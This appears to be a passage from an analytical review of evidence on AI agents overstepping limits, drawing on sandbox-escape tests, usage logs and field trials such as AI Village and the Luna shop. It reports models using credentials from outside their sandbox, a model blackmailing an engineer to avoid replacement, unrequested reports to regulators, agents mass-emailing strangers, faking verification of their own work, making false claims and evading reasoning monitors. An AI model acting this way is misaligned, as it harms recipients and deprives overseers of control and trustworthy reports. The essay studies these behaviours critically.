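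Results for the newest models first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping its sandbox. In those cases, the model was supposed to leave the job unfinished and explain why. Mythos 5.2 instead used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

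The later article on Siren, with just over 1,700 scenarios, adds a narrower measure, in which Anthropic counts a use as misaligned only if no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow it.

| Model | Used files or credentials from outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
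| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Anthropic gives the range in the last three rows for its four newest models together, which are those three and Haiku 5.5. The two columns come from slightly different sets of scenarios, so the ratio between them is only approximate, but roughly a third of what Mythos 5 took from outside seems to have had some defensible reading.

The new models did much worse on a third measure. They looked outside the sandbox, or tried to reach something there, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A company that runs an agent next to private files may care more about that rate than about the 3.1%, because opening a file can already be a breach, and would have counted as one in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment.

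### Why the newer models took less

All these models faced the same kind of test, so access alone cannot explain why one model used its access in 39% of scenarios and another in 3.1%. Lack of skill doesn't explain the difference either. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in the company's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The newest models also looked outside often enough to show that they could find the hole, but they usually left what was there alone.

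Training is an obvious possible explanation for the improvement. Anthropic added material that discourages models from crossing limits, both to the examples its models learn from and to some of the environments used for reinforcement learning, where they learn by trial and reward. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that O'Rahilly thinks this may be the main reason. But according to Infobae, Anthropic concedes that the added training is not enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* adds that this model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning.

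The spread is good evidence that something in how Anthropic made these models changed their conduct, but weak evidence of what it was, because finished models differ in many ways. A cleaner experiment would be to train one model twice, with and without the added material, and run Siren on both. Reinforcement learning can increase or decrease tool use, as Zeng and colleagues found with Python and Kim and colleagues with a zoom tool, so a fall during that stage doesn't identify the cause.

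#### Writing the boundary down

Models probably reached outside the sandbox in some cases because they didn't know where its boundary was. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. The rules forbid, for example, reading the host machine's files and using credentials unrelated to the task, and they require the model to stop and report when it lacks access it needs. With these additions, models reached outside 68% to 96% less often, depending on the model, and the newest models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer.

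Confusion can't explain all of these cases. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still went outside its bounds in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the rules in its prompt. Every model's rate fell by at least 68% with the rules, so Mythos 5 must have done this in at least roughly three quarters of scenarios without them. In a typical case of misaligned use, the agent reads a credential and runs a command with it, reasoning that the task permits this. Anthropic's researchers take that as a sign that the model puts its task before security.

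Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting the hole to the people in charge of the sandbox, which cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. Similarly, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* found that models refused far more often once the set-up offered refusing as a recognised action.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better if it thinks it is being tested. In Siren, the four newest models raised this suspicion in their written reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The models that took less also suspected a test more often. Anthropic doesn't know whether the suspicion makes them cautious or whether training produced both.

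The published figures put a rough limit on how much this could matter. The newest models each voiced suspicion in at most 67% of scenarios, so each voiced none in at least 33%. Their highest rate of misaligned use was 1.6%. Even if all the misaligned use occurred in runs without voiced suspicion, the rate in those runs would be at most about 5% (1.6 ÷ 33). Mythos 5's rate was 25.8% over all its runs, so voiced suspicion alone can't account for the difference between the generations.

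This calculation is weak because it relies on voiced awareness, and a model can register that a scenario looks artificial without writing it down. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from a separate behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high on treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving these rates with hardly any estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

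Believing that it is in a test can also make a model less cautious. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the company had told them they were in a simulation. Similarly, a model that mistakes a real restaurant for a simulated one might phone it at midnight. Anthropic's constitution tries to prevent this by asking Claude to act the same way whether or not it suspects a test, since it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

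### Emails that nobody asked for

The best-known test of a model sending messages nobody requested is from May 2025, when Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional pharmaceutical company. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model found evidence of falsified clinical trial data and sent detailed documentation to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom.

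Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 says the model could send email and had a system prompt telling it to act boldly in service of its values, so the prompts were less vague than The Decoder says. The test is therefore poor evidence that a model with an email account will report its employer by default, but better evidence that general encouragement can lead a model to message a regulator, even if the developer never had that in mind and just wanted a more energetic assistant.

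Anthropic also tested Opus 4 in a scenario where it learned from emails that a newer model might replace it. In 84% of runs, it tried to blackmail the engineer responsible by threatening to leak private information. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes similar scenarios in which a model had a harmless job, such as managing company email, and nobody instructed it to do harm. However, the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals. The rates therefore show that models can act this way under pressure, but they don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary email work.

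The unrequested actions in later system cards look more like overzealous work than moral campaigns. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a simulated user who asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model leaked information in the process. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Measurements of the model's internal states suggest that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. As with the probes for tool need, being able to read a signal doesn't establish that it influences the action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 and voiced more suspicion of being tested.

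#### Whether a model should ever report wrongdoing

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that software should sometimes report wrongdoing, mainly because companies know far more about what their software does than its users can find out. They give the example of website pop-ups that ask visitors for consent to data collection. Researchers have found websites that collect the data without consent, even though the law is clear. Software that noticed this could alert the company, then an auditor, and finally regulators and the user.

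They are much more hesitant about reporting users. One example is a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. They would protect privacy in the home very strongly and treat any disclosure about a user as an exception to confidentiality that needs its own justification.

Error rates are another argument against such reports, as are Anthropic's doubts about Claude's judgement. Suppose a model reads a million company mailboxes, of which 100 contain evidence of serious fraud. If it correctly reports 95 of these and wrongly reports one in every thousand innocent mailboxes, it will make about 1,000 false accusations and 95 true ones, so more than nine in ten will be false. The model also can't easily check a suspicion by asking people in the office, and anyone who knows that it reports fraud can plant false evidence.

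Slavkovik and colleagues try to answer this kind of objection with rules for reporting. In their scheme, a report is protected only if the agent had privileged access to the information, alleges serious wrongdoing, isn't contradicted by reliable evidence and uses an authorised channel. The agent must report first to internal compliance staff, except in urgent cases, when it may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. Opus 4's message to the drug regulator might qualify if the company had authorised that channel and patients were in danger, but its message to the newsroom would not, because the scheme doesn't include the press as a channel.

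The scheme helps with false accusations only if a person reads the reports before they do any damage. Even then, someone has to go through the roughly 1,000 wrong reports in the example. That workload seems tolerable for a compliance department, but much less so for a regulator receiving such reports from thousands of companies. Slavkovik and colleagues also raise two legal questions that the scheme leaves open: who is liable for a wrongful report, and whether laws that protect human whistleblowers also cover an engineer who builds software to do the reporting.

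### Training that carries over to new situations

Training a model on cases that resemble a test can improve its score without changing its conduct elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting with tools. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped.

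Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release and has trained its models not to cross limits. If that training closely resembled Siren, the 3.1% figure may make models look better behaved than they would be with a phone line or a payment card. Mythos 5.2's unexplained improvement is mildly reassuring, because the training against crossing limits doesn't seem to have produced all of it. Testing models with other tools and on another kind of job would be a better check.

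OpenAI has held back a model because of poor test results. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, particularly for work as an agent. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. For example, a model with this fault might confirm a restaurant table for eight without mentioning that the restaurant wants it back by half past nine. The new model also showed more signs of suspecting that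 it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

### Checks from outside the companies

For nearly all of this evidence, the company that trained the model also wrote the scenarios, chose the scoring and decided what to publish. Outside groups get some access. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

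Their work doesn't necessarily check the sandbox result. The METR findings that thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* concern how well the model does AI research, and some of them repeat what Anthropic told METR. METR also received a version that was stronger at such research than the one Anthropic released. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety compared that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, but didn't test the models.

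Two outside observations bear more directly on unauthorised access. The UK institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during its own cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model read files outside its environment, and in the same card the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour to "low". These are the two models that did worst in Siren, so the outside reports are consistent with Anthropic's ranking. But single observations can't confirm a rate. To do that, an outside group would have to write its own scenarios, keep them out of the companies' training data and run them on the newest models.

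## Usage records of deployed agents

Usage records cover work that people gave to agents for their own reasons, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the task and the tools. One of the broadest studies of such records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software runs Claude, and data from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish.

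The researchers could not read the API calls because of privacy rules, so Claude classified them from the system prompt and the conversation up to each call. By its count, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

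The 73% is probably too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent sorts customers' messages, the conversation contains text from people who have no say over what the agent does. Claude may also have missed some human involvement, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's own software holds calls for review.

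People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who tend to supervise less closely.

### Why 0.8% is still a lot of actions

Suppose a company has 500 employees, and its agents make 40 tool calls a day for each of them. That is 20,000 calls a day, and at the 0.8% rate, 160 of them can't be undone. If the agents get one in a hundred of those wrong, they will make one or two irreversible mistakes every working day, or about 400 a year.

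Some products operate on a far larger scale. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a sample of one week's traffic in June 2026 from GitHub Copilot, a programming product. The sample alone contained 774.7 million tool calls. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, that would be about 6.2 million calls. The real number is probably much lower, because programming agents mostly read files, edit them and run commands, and most edits are easy to reverse.

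Anthropic's overall percentages don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved. Of the calls in its sample, about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, and roughly 8,000 of all calls in the sample were irreversible. Anywhere from none to all of those 8,000 could be among the 270,000.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.)

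Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to approve everything, even in their first week. Harder tasks could also explain some of the extra interruptions.

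When an action can't be undone, interrupting an agent gives a user less control than approving the action beforehand. Interrupting works well for code, which a user can inspect and change back. But if a booking model phones the wrong restaurant, interrupting it ten seconds later can't undo the call.

The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause. Users' trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product probably contributed.

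### Whether people read what they approve

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a different approach, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans more closely than individual commands.

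To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. Even so, the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading after many prompts.

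In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off. Several preferred to restrict an agent to a particular file or folder.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

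On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The February approval rates therefore reflect an older default. A new user who never sees a prompt today may not have decided to trust the model, because auto mode may have been on by default.

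Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety software had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps partly based on the work they were doing, and the rates among all sessions may be different.

Cursor, another programming product, has made a similar change. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The classifier sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find another way to continue, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode. This is an improvement if the agent finds a narrower command, but not if it reaches the blocked result by another route.

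Other applications often don't ask the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined how applications handle destructive tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The application prompted the user in 31.9% of all pairings of these tools with 25 applications. In some of the other pairings, the server itself asked the user or refused the call. These figures describe what the software would do, not how often people use the tools.

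### When Claude stops to ask

Claude Code can also limit itself by stopping to ask a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and Anthropic found that its questions increased faster with difficulty than users' interruptions did. The table gives the most common reasons for the questions and the interruptions, again as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
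|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add missing context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
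| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 11% is a share of stops, so it doesn't measure how often Claude sought approval when it should have. Measuring that would mean identifying the risky actions and counting how many Claude took without asking. The figure may also understate Claude's caution, because Claude Code's software was already asking for approval of individual actions. The 12% includes the times Claude asked for a missing credential, which is what Anthropic wants it to do, but not the times it found one elsewhere and used it.

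Many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. Users supplied a correction or missing context in about a third of them, but other interruptions happened because users were tired of waiting or had what they needed. A higher interruption rate is therefore only weak evidence of closer supervision.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

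The two studies may not have counted the same thing. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with an example that uses it. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. The studies also cover different users and months, so it is unclear whether Claude asks more often than people interrupt, and the answer may depend on which questions are counted.

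Users in SWE-chat controlled the agent mostly through their next message. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Their interruptions often came when Claude had finished a plan and was about to carry it out. The tool call that ends planning was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it made up 0.1% of all calls. This fits the high rejection rate for plans and suggests that people use an approval step more actively when it covers a whole plan.

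### Who starts the agent

In the Copilot records, Liu and colleagues classify 87% of model runs as "agent-initiated", meaning every run after the first in a turn. Every turn began with a user's message, so the figure does not measure how often agents start work on their own. The sample contained 95.1 million turns and 760.5 million model runs, an average of eight runs per message.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) recorded what triggered 635,886 sessions of cloud agents on public GitHub projects. People started most of them by writing a comment, assigning an issue or typing a prompt. Another 10.8% came through other programs, such as Slack, and some of these may have started without a person. A failed automatic check on the code triggered 1.9%, and a security, quality or coverage alert triggered 0.3%. Schedules and other rare triggers together made up 0.1%. This breakdown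 would look very different for agents that run on a heartbeat timer.

### The missing count of unused tools

All of these records count the calls that agents made, but calculating a call rate also requires the number of times an agent had a tool available and didn't use it. Suppose a company's records contain 1,000 phone calls, each from a separate conversation. If the phone tool was available in 2,000 conversations, the call rate is 50%, but if it was available in a million, the rate is 0.1%.

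Anthropic should be able to count how often each tool was offered to Claude, because every request includes the list of available tools, but its study doesn't report these counts. Even with them, readers could calculate how often Claude used a tool it was offered, but not which conversations needed a phone call.

In a small experiment, *CodeCompass* (2026) gave a coding agent a tool that shows how the parts of a program depend on each other. The agent used the tool in 37 of 88 trials (42%). It never used it in the 30 trials on structural dependencies, the tool's main purpose, apparently because ordinary file searches worked fairly well. A usage record would have included only the 37 trials with a call, so it would not have shown that the agent usually worked without the tool.

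Download counts come closer to measuring which tools are available than which ones agents use. Stein (2026) studied 177,436 public tools in *How are AI agents used?*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

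However, Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool in it, and a server usually contains several tools. If a developer installs a server with twenty tools and the agent calls only one, all twenty are each counted as used once. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to act, but weak evidence of how often agents use them.

### What single calls leave out

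Anthropic can't link separate API requests into sessions, so its sample doesn't show how one call leads to the next. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, a model sent two payments of $1,000 to get around a $1,000 limit. The first payment would look permissible if it were sampled alone. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to long tasks. An agent that edits files 200 times is 200 times as likely to appear as one that makes a single phone call.

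Full session logs avoid this problem and let researchers compare what an agent reported with what it did. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

### Phones and messages in the records

None of these records gives the share of tool calls that were phone calls. Stein includes phone calls as a category of tool but reports no separate figure for them. If Claude labelled every phone call and outgoing email in Anthropic's sample as irreversible, together they made up at most 0.8% of the sample. The share could be higher, since Claude may have treated a routine call or reminder as harmless and easy to correct.

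Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls in the sample from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be acting, then averaged the scores for similar tasks. Restaurant reservations scored between 3 and 4, because the agents were carrying out small, well-defined requests. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, and routine checks set off by a heartbeat timer scored 8.0, though both scored low for risk. Some of the riskiest groups of tasks appeared to be security tests, and Anthropic couldn't always tell a simulated action from a real one.

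Programming dominates the rest. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. In the 28.5 million tool calls studied by Richards and colleagues, the closest category to messaging was a group of GitHub operations that included posting comments and reading issues, which made up 3.8% of calls. Of the two million calls in SWE-chat, 1.4% went to tools that users had added through the Model Context Protocol, and these could include email or chat tools.

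*Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports on workshops where people who maintain biological databases worked with Claude Code. Even among these users, 47% of the 5,816 tool calls were shell commands, while 13% looked up terms in a scientific vocabulary. The vocabulary tool was the one most specific to their field, and its frequent use suggests that agents do call a specialised tool when the work often requires it. The same might be true of a phone, but programmers rarely need their agents to phone anyone, so programmers' usage records are a poor guide to what an agent would do for a user whose work depends on calls.

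## Field trials and incidents with agents that had phones, email and money

A few projects have given agents tools that programmers rarely need, such as an email account, a phone line or a payment card, and let them deal with outsiders. These trials have no control groups, and the people running them sometimes step in. But the agents have many tools for days or months, whereas most of the experiments offered one tool and one question.

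### Hundreds of thank-you emails

AI Village is a long-running project of the non-profit Sage. Agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and work on a new goal every week or so. Each has a computer with internet access and a Google account with email. According to AI Village, the organisers typically send an opening message and one to four more messages a week.

On 22 December 2025, AI Digest asked ten agents to do random acts of kindness. *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the opening message, which did not mention email and asked for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts" as the agents could manage by the end of the week. The acts had to reach a variety of people, and each counted only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated.

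Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the published account of what followed, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. According to this account, the agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day, or roughly one every ten minutes, since the agents ran for about four hours a day. Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven. Many of the emails went to well-known programmers who had never heard of the project. The account gives a total of 157 acts by Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether that count covers one agent or all of them. It also mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

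Very few of the acts therefore counted under the organisers' rule. The agents recorded an act as verified after checking that the email appeared in the Sent folder, which they could do without anybody's help, instead of getting the required confirmation.

One of the emails, sent to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, is much better documented. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, recovered the agents' own messages about it. Opus found Pike's address in the records of a public code project. It then needed several short sessions of clicking through Gmail to enter the address, the subject and six paragraphs of praise. Afterward, its Sent folder went from 58 emails to 59. Pike posted the email with a furious response, which confirms that it arrived.

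#### The goal and the tool

The goal set in the opening message explains a lot of this. The agents had five days to do as many acts as possible for people, and they couldn't do physical favors, so sending short messages to strangers was an easy way to do well. They already had email, but Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, told Willison that they had not emailed many people until recently. The week before, their goal had been to play chess against each other, which gave them little reason to write to anyone.

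Access to email still influenced which kind of kindness the agents chose. Gemini 3 Pro planned to fix bugs in other people's software, which also fits the goal. To separate the influence of email from that of the goal, the organisers would have to run the same goal without email, and the same accounts with a goal that doesn't reward volume. Nobody seems to have done this. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the project has released more than a year of its records to researchers, who could make a rougher comparison by counting the emails sent per hour under each past goal.

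An earlier episode suggests that how much agents use their tools also depends on the model. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two goals from earlier in the project, reducing global poverty and creating a popular daily puzzle game. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote what they had built. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each, and o3 sent none. The Claude agents averaged about 75 attempts each, about ten times as many emails as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro sent.

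All of these agents could send email and worked towards the same goals, so neither the tool nor the goals can explain the difference. Their shared chat might partly explain it. If one Claude agent announces an email campaign and the other three join in, their behavior is closer to a single observation than to four independent ones.

Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone, because the Claude agents had invented most of the addresses. Email to an invented address usually bounces, but a call to a made-up phone number may well reach a stranger. Most of the emails also contained false claims. For example, the charity Heifer International had declined to adopt the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, but the agents later wrote that Heifer had validated it and that it was in use around the world.

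Tekofsky also mentions that o3, which had no phone, insisted that it had one and that the other agents could rely on it to call venues for an event. Anyone who asks an agent what tools it has should therefore check the answer against the tool list.

#### What made the agents stop

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and the organisers added the same rule to the agents' prompt. The agents then stopped sending unsolicited emails. Two prominent programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, had also complained. Sonnet's account puts the complaints first, on Christmas Day, which makes it look as though the agents had begun to respond to the people they were bothering.

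However, the timing in Sonnet's account doesn't match the log that Willison recovered. The account puts the complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but the log shows that Opus emailed van Rossum at 10:28 am in California, which is 18:28 in the time zone the account appears to use. The account also quotes an agent as writing that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy". So the agents probably read the complaints on the 26th, after the organiser had forbidden the emails. The episode is good evidence that these agents obeyed a direct instruction from the person in charge, but it barely supports the claim that they would have stopped because recipients objected.

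The agents also interpreted the instruction narrowly. With email ruled out, they began preparing contributions to strangers' GitHub projects, which would have landed in many of the same people's inboxes. Binksmith ruled those out 37 minutes after the first instruction, and the agents stopped again. They then built a web form for help requests and asked him to approve it. When he didn't answer, they wrote notes for continuing the work another day.

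Willison at first thought the organisers should have removed the agents' email accounts instead of relying on a prompt, but then realised that an agent with an open computer could register for a free account elsewhere. A list of tools barely limits such an agent, so people who want a hard limit have to restrict what the computer can reach. Willison's main objection was that nobody reviewed the emails before they went out. Approving one email every ten minutes per agent would have been slow, but a person reading two dozen of them on the first afternoon would probably have noticed the problem. Binksmith conceded that the organisers should have changed the prompt sooner, when the agents began writing to charities.

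### A shop with a phone line and a company card

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, tests agents by letting them run real businesses. It began with vending machines in the offices of AI companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to help with ordering and restocking (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

In 2026, it signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and also has email, a phone line and security cameras. Its instructions, as worded in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, were to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit.

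#### What Luna did without step-by-step instructions

Luna chose what to sell, mostly books, candles and games, and set the prices and opening hours. The founders told Good Morning America that it then worked out that somebody had to be there to open the shop every day. It wrote a job listing and posted it on the job site Indeed. It also found painters on the business directory Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

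The agent used its phone line to call people when the work required it, apparently without being told whom to call or when. But Andon Labs had set the goal, and it would be hard to open a shop without contacting anyone. The agent needed the phone for its task, so the example of the painters doesn't show that having a phone makes an agent want to call.

Reports differ on how Luna interviewed applicants. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs' launch post, which refers to phone interviews. Hoodline (2026), drawing on NBC Bay Area, reports that Luna interviewed Felix Johnson, whom it hired, over Zoom. In the Bloomberg story, an applicant tells Luna that its camera is off, and Luna answers that it is an AI and has no face. These accounts are consistent if Luna interviewed by voice, at least sometimes through video-call software with no picture on its side, and Andon Labs used "phone" loosely.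 The interviews are good evidence that Luna would speak to strangers on its own, but they can't all be counted as phone calls.

Some of these conversations lasted only five to fifteen minutes and led straight to a job offer. Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates" and deter good ones.

It is hard to establish how much of the work was Luna's. When somebody online asked for logs that separate its decisions from people's, the reply was *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for Andon Market's website. In it, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. A model's description of its own conduct cannot replace the logs. People at Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employ the staff and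 sort out their pay when Luna cancels a shift. The company also has a stake in the answer, since its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

#### What Luna left undone

Andon Labs has been open about Luna's failures, and its reports of them are easier to believe than its reports of Luna's successes. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also scheduled too few people for busy weekends, and changed this only after the team discussed it. Luna had everything it needed to draw up a better rota, so a lack of access didn't cause these failures.

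In the best-documented lapse, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further step. Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us". The company eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

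A model doesn't read a policy stored in a file until something retrieves it, so the policy has no effect if a late arrival doesn't prompt a search for it. This is only a guess about Luna, but it would explain why a single question from Andon Labs was enough. It's less clear that Luna's patience was a mistake. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thinks a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner, but the employee may not see Luna's patience as a fault.

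The dismissal followed a human prompt but the hiring did not, so The Next Web is wrong to conclude that every decision of consequence so far has followed one. The conclusion holds only if the original instruction to open a shop counts as a prompt, and then it would be true of anything Luna could do.

Luna also did badly at ordinary correspondence. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's psychiatry division tried to buy mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. The visitors and Luna then exchanged emails for about two weeks. Payment links failed, some messages got no reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

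#### Needless orders

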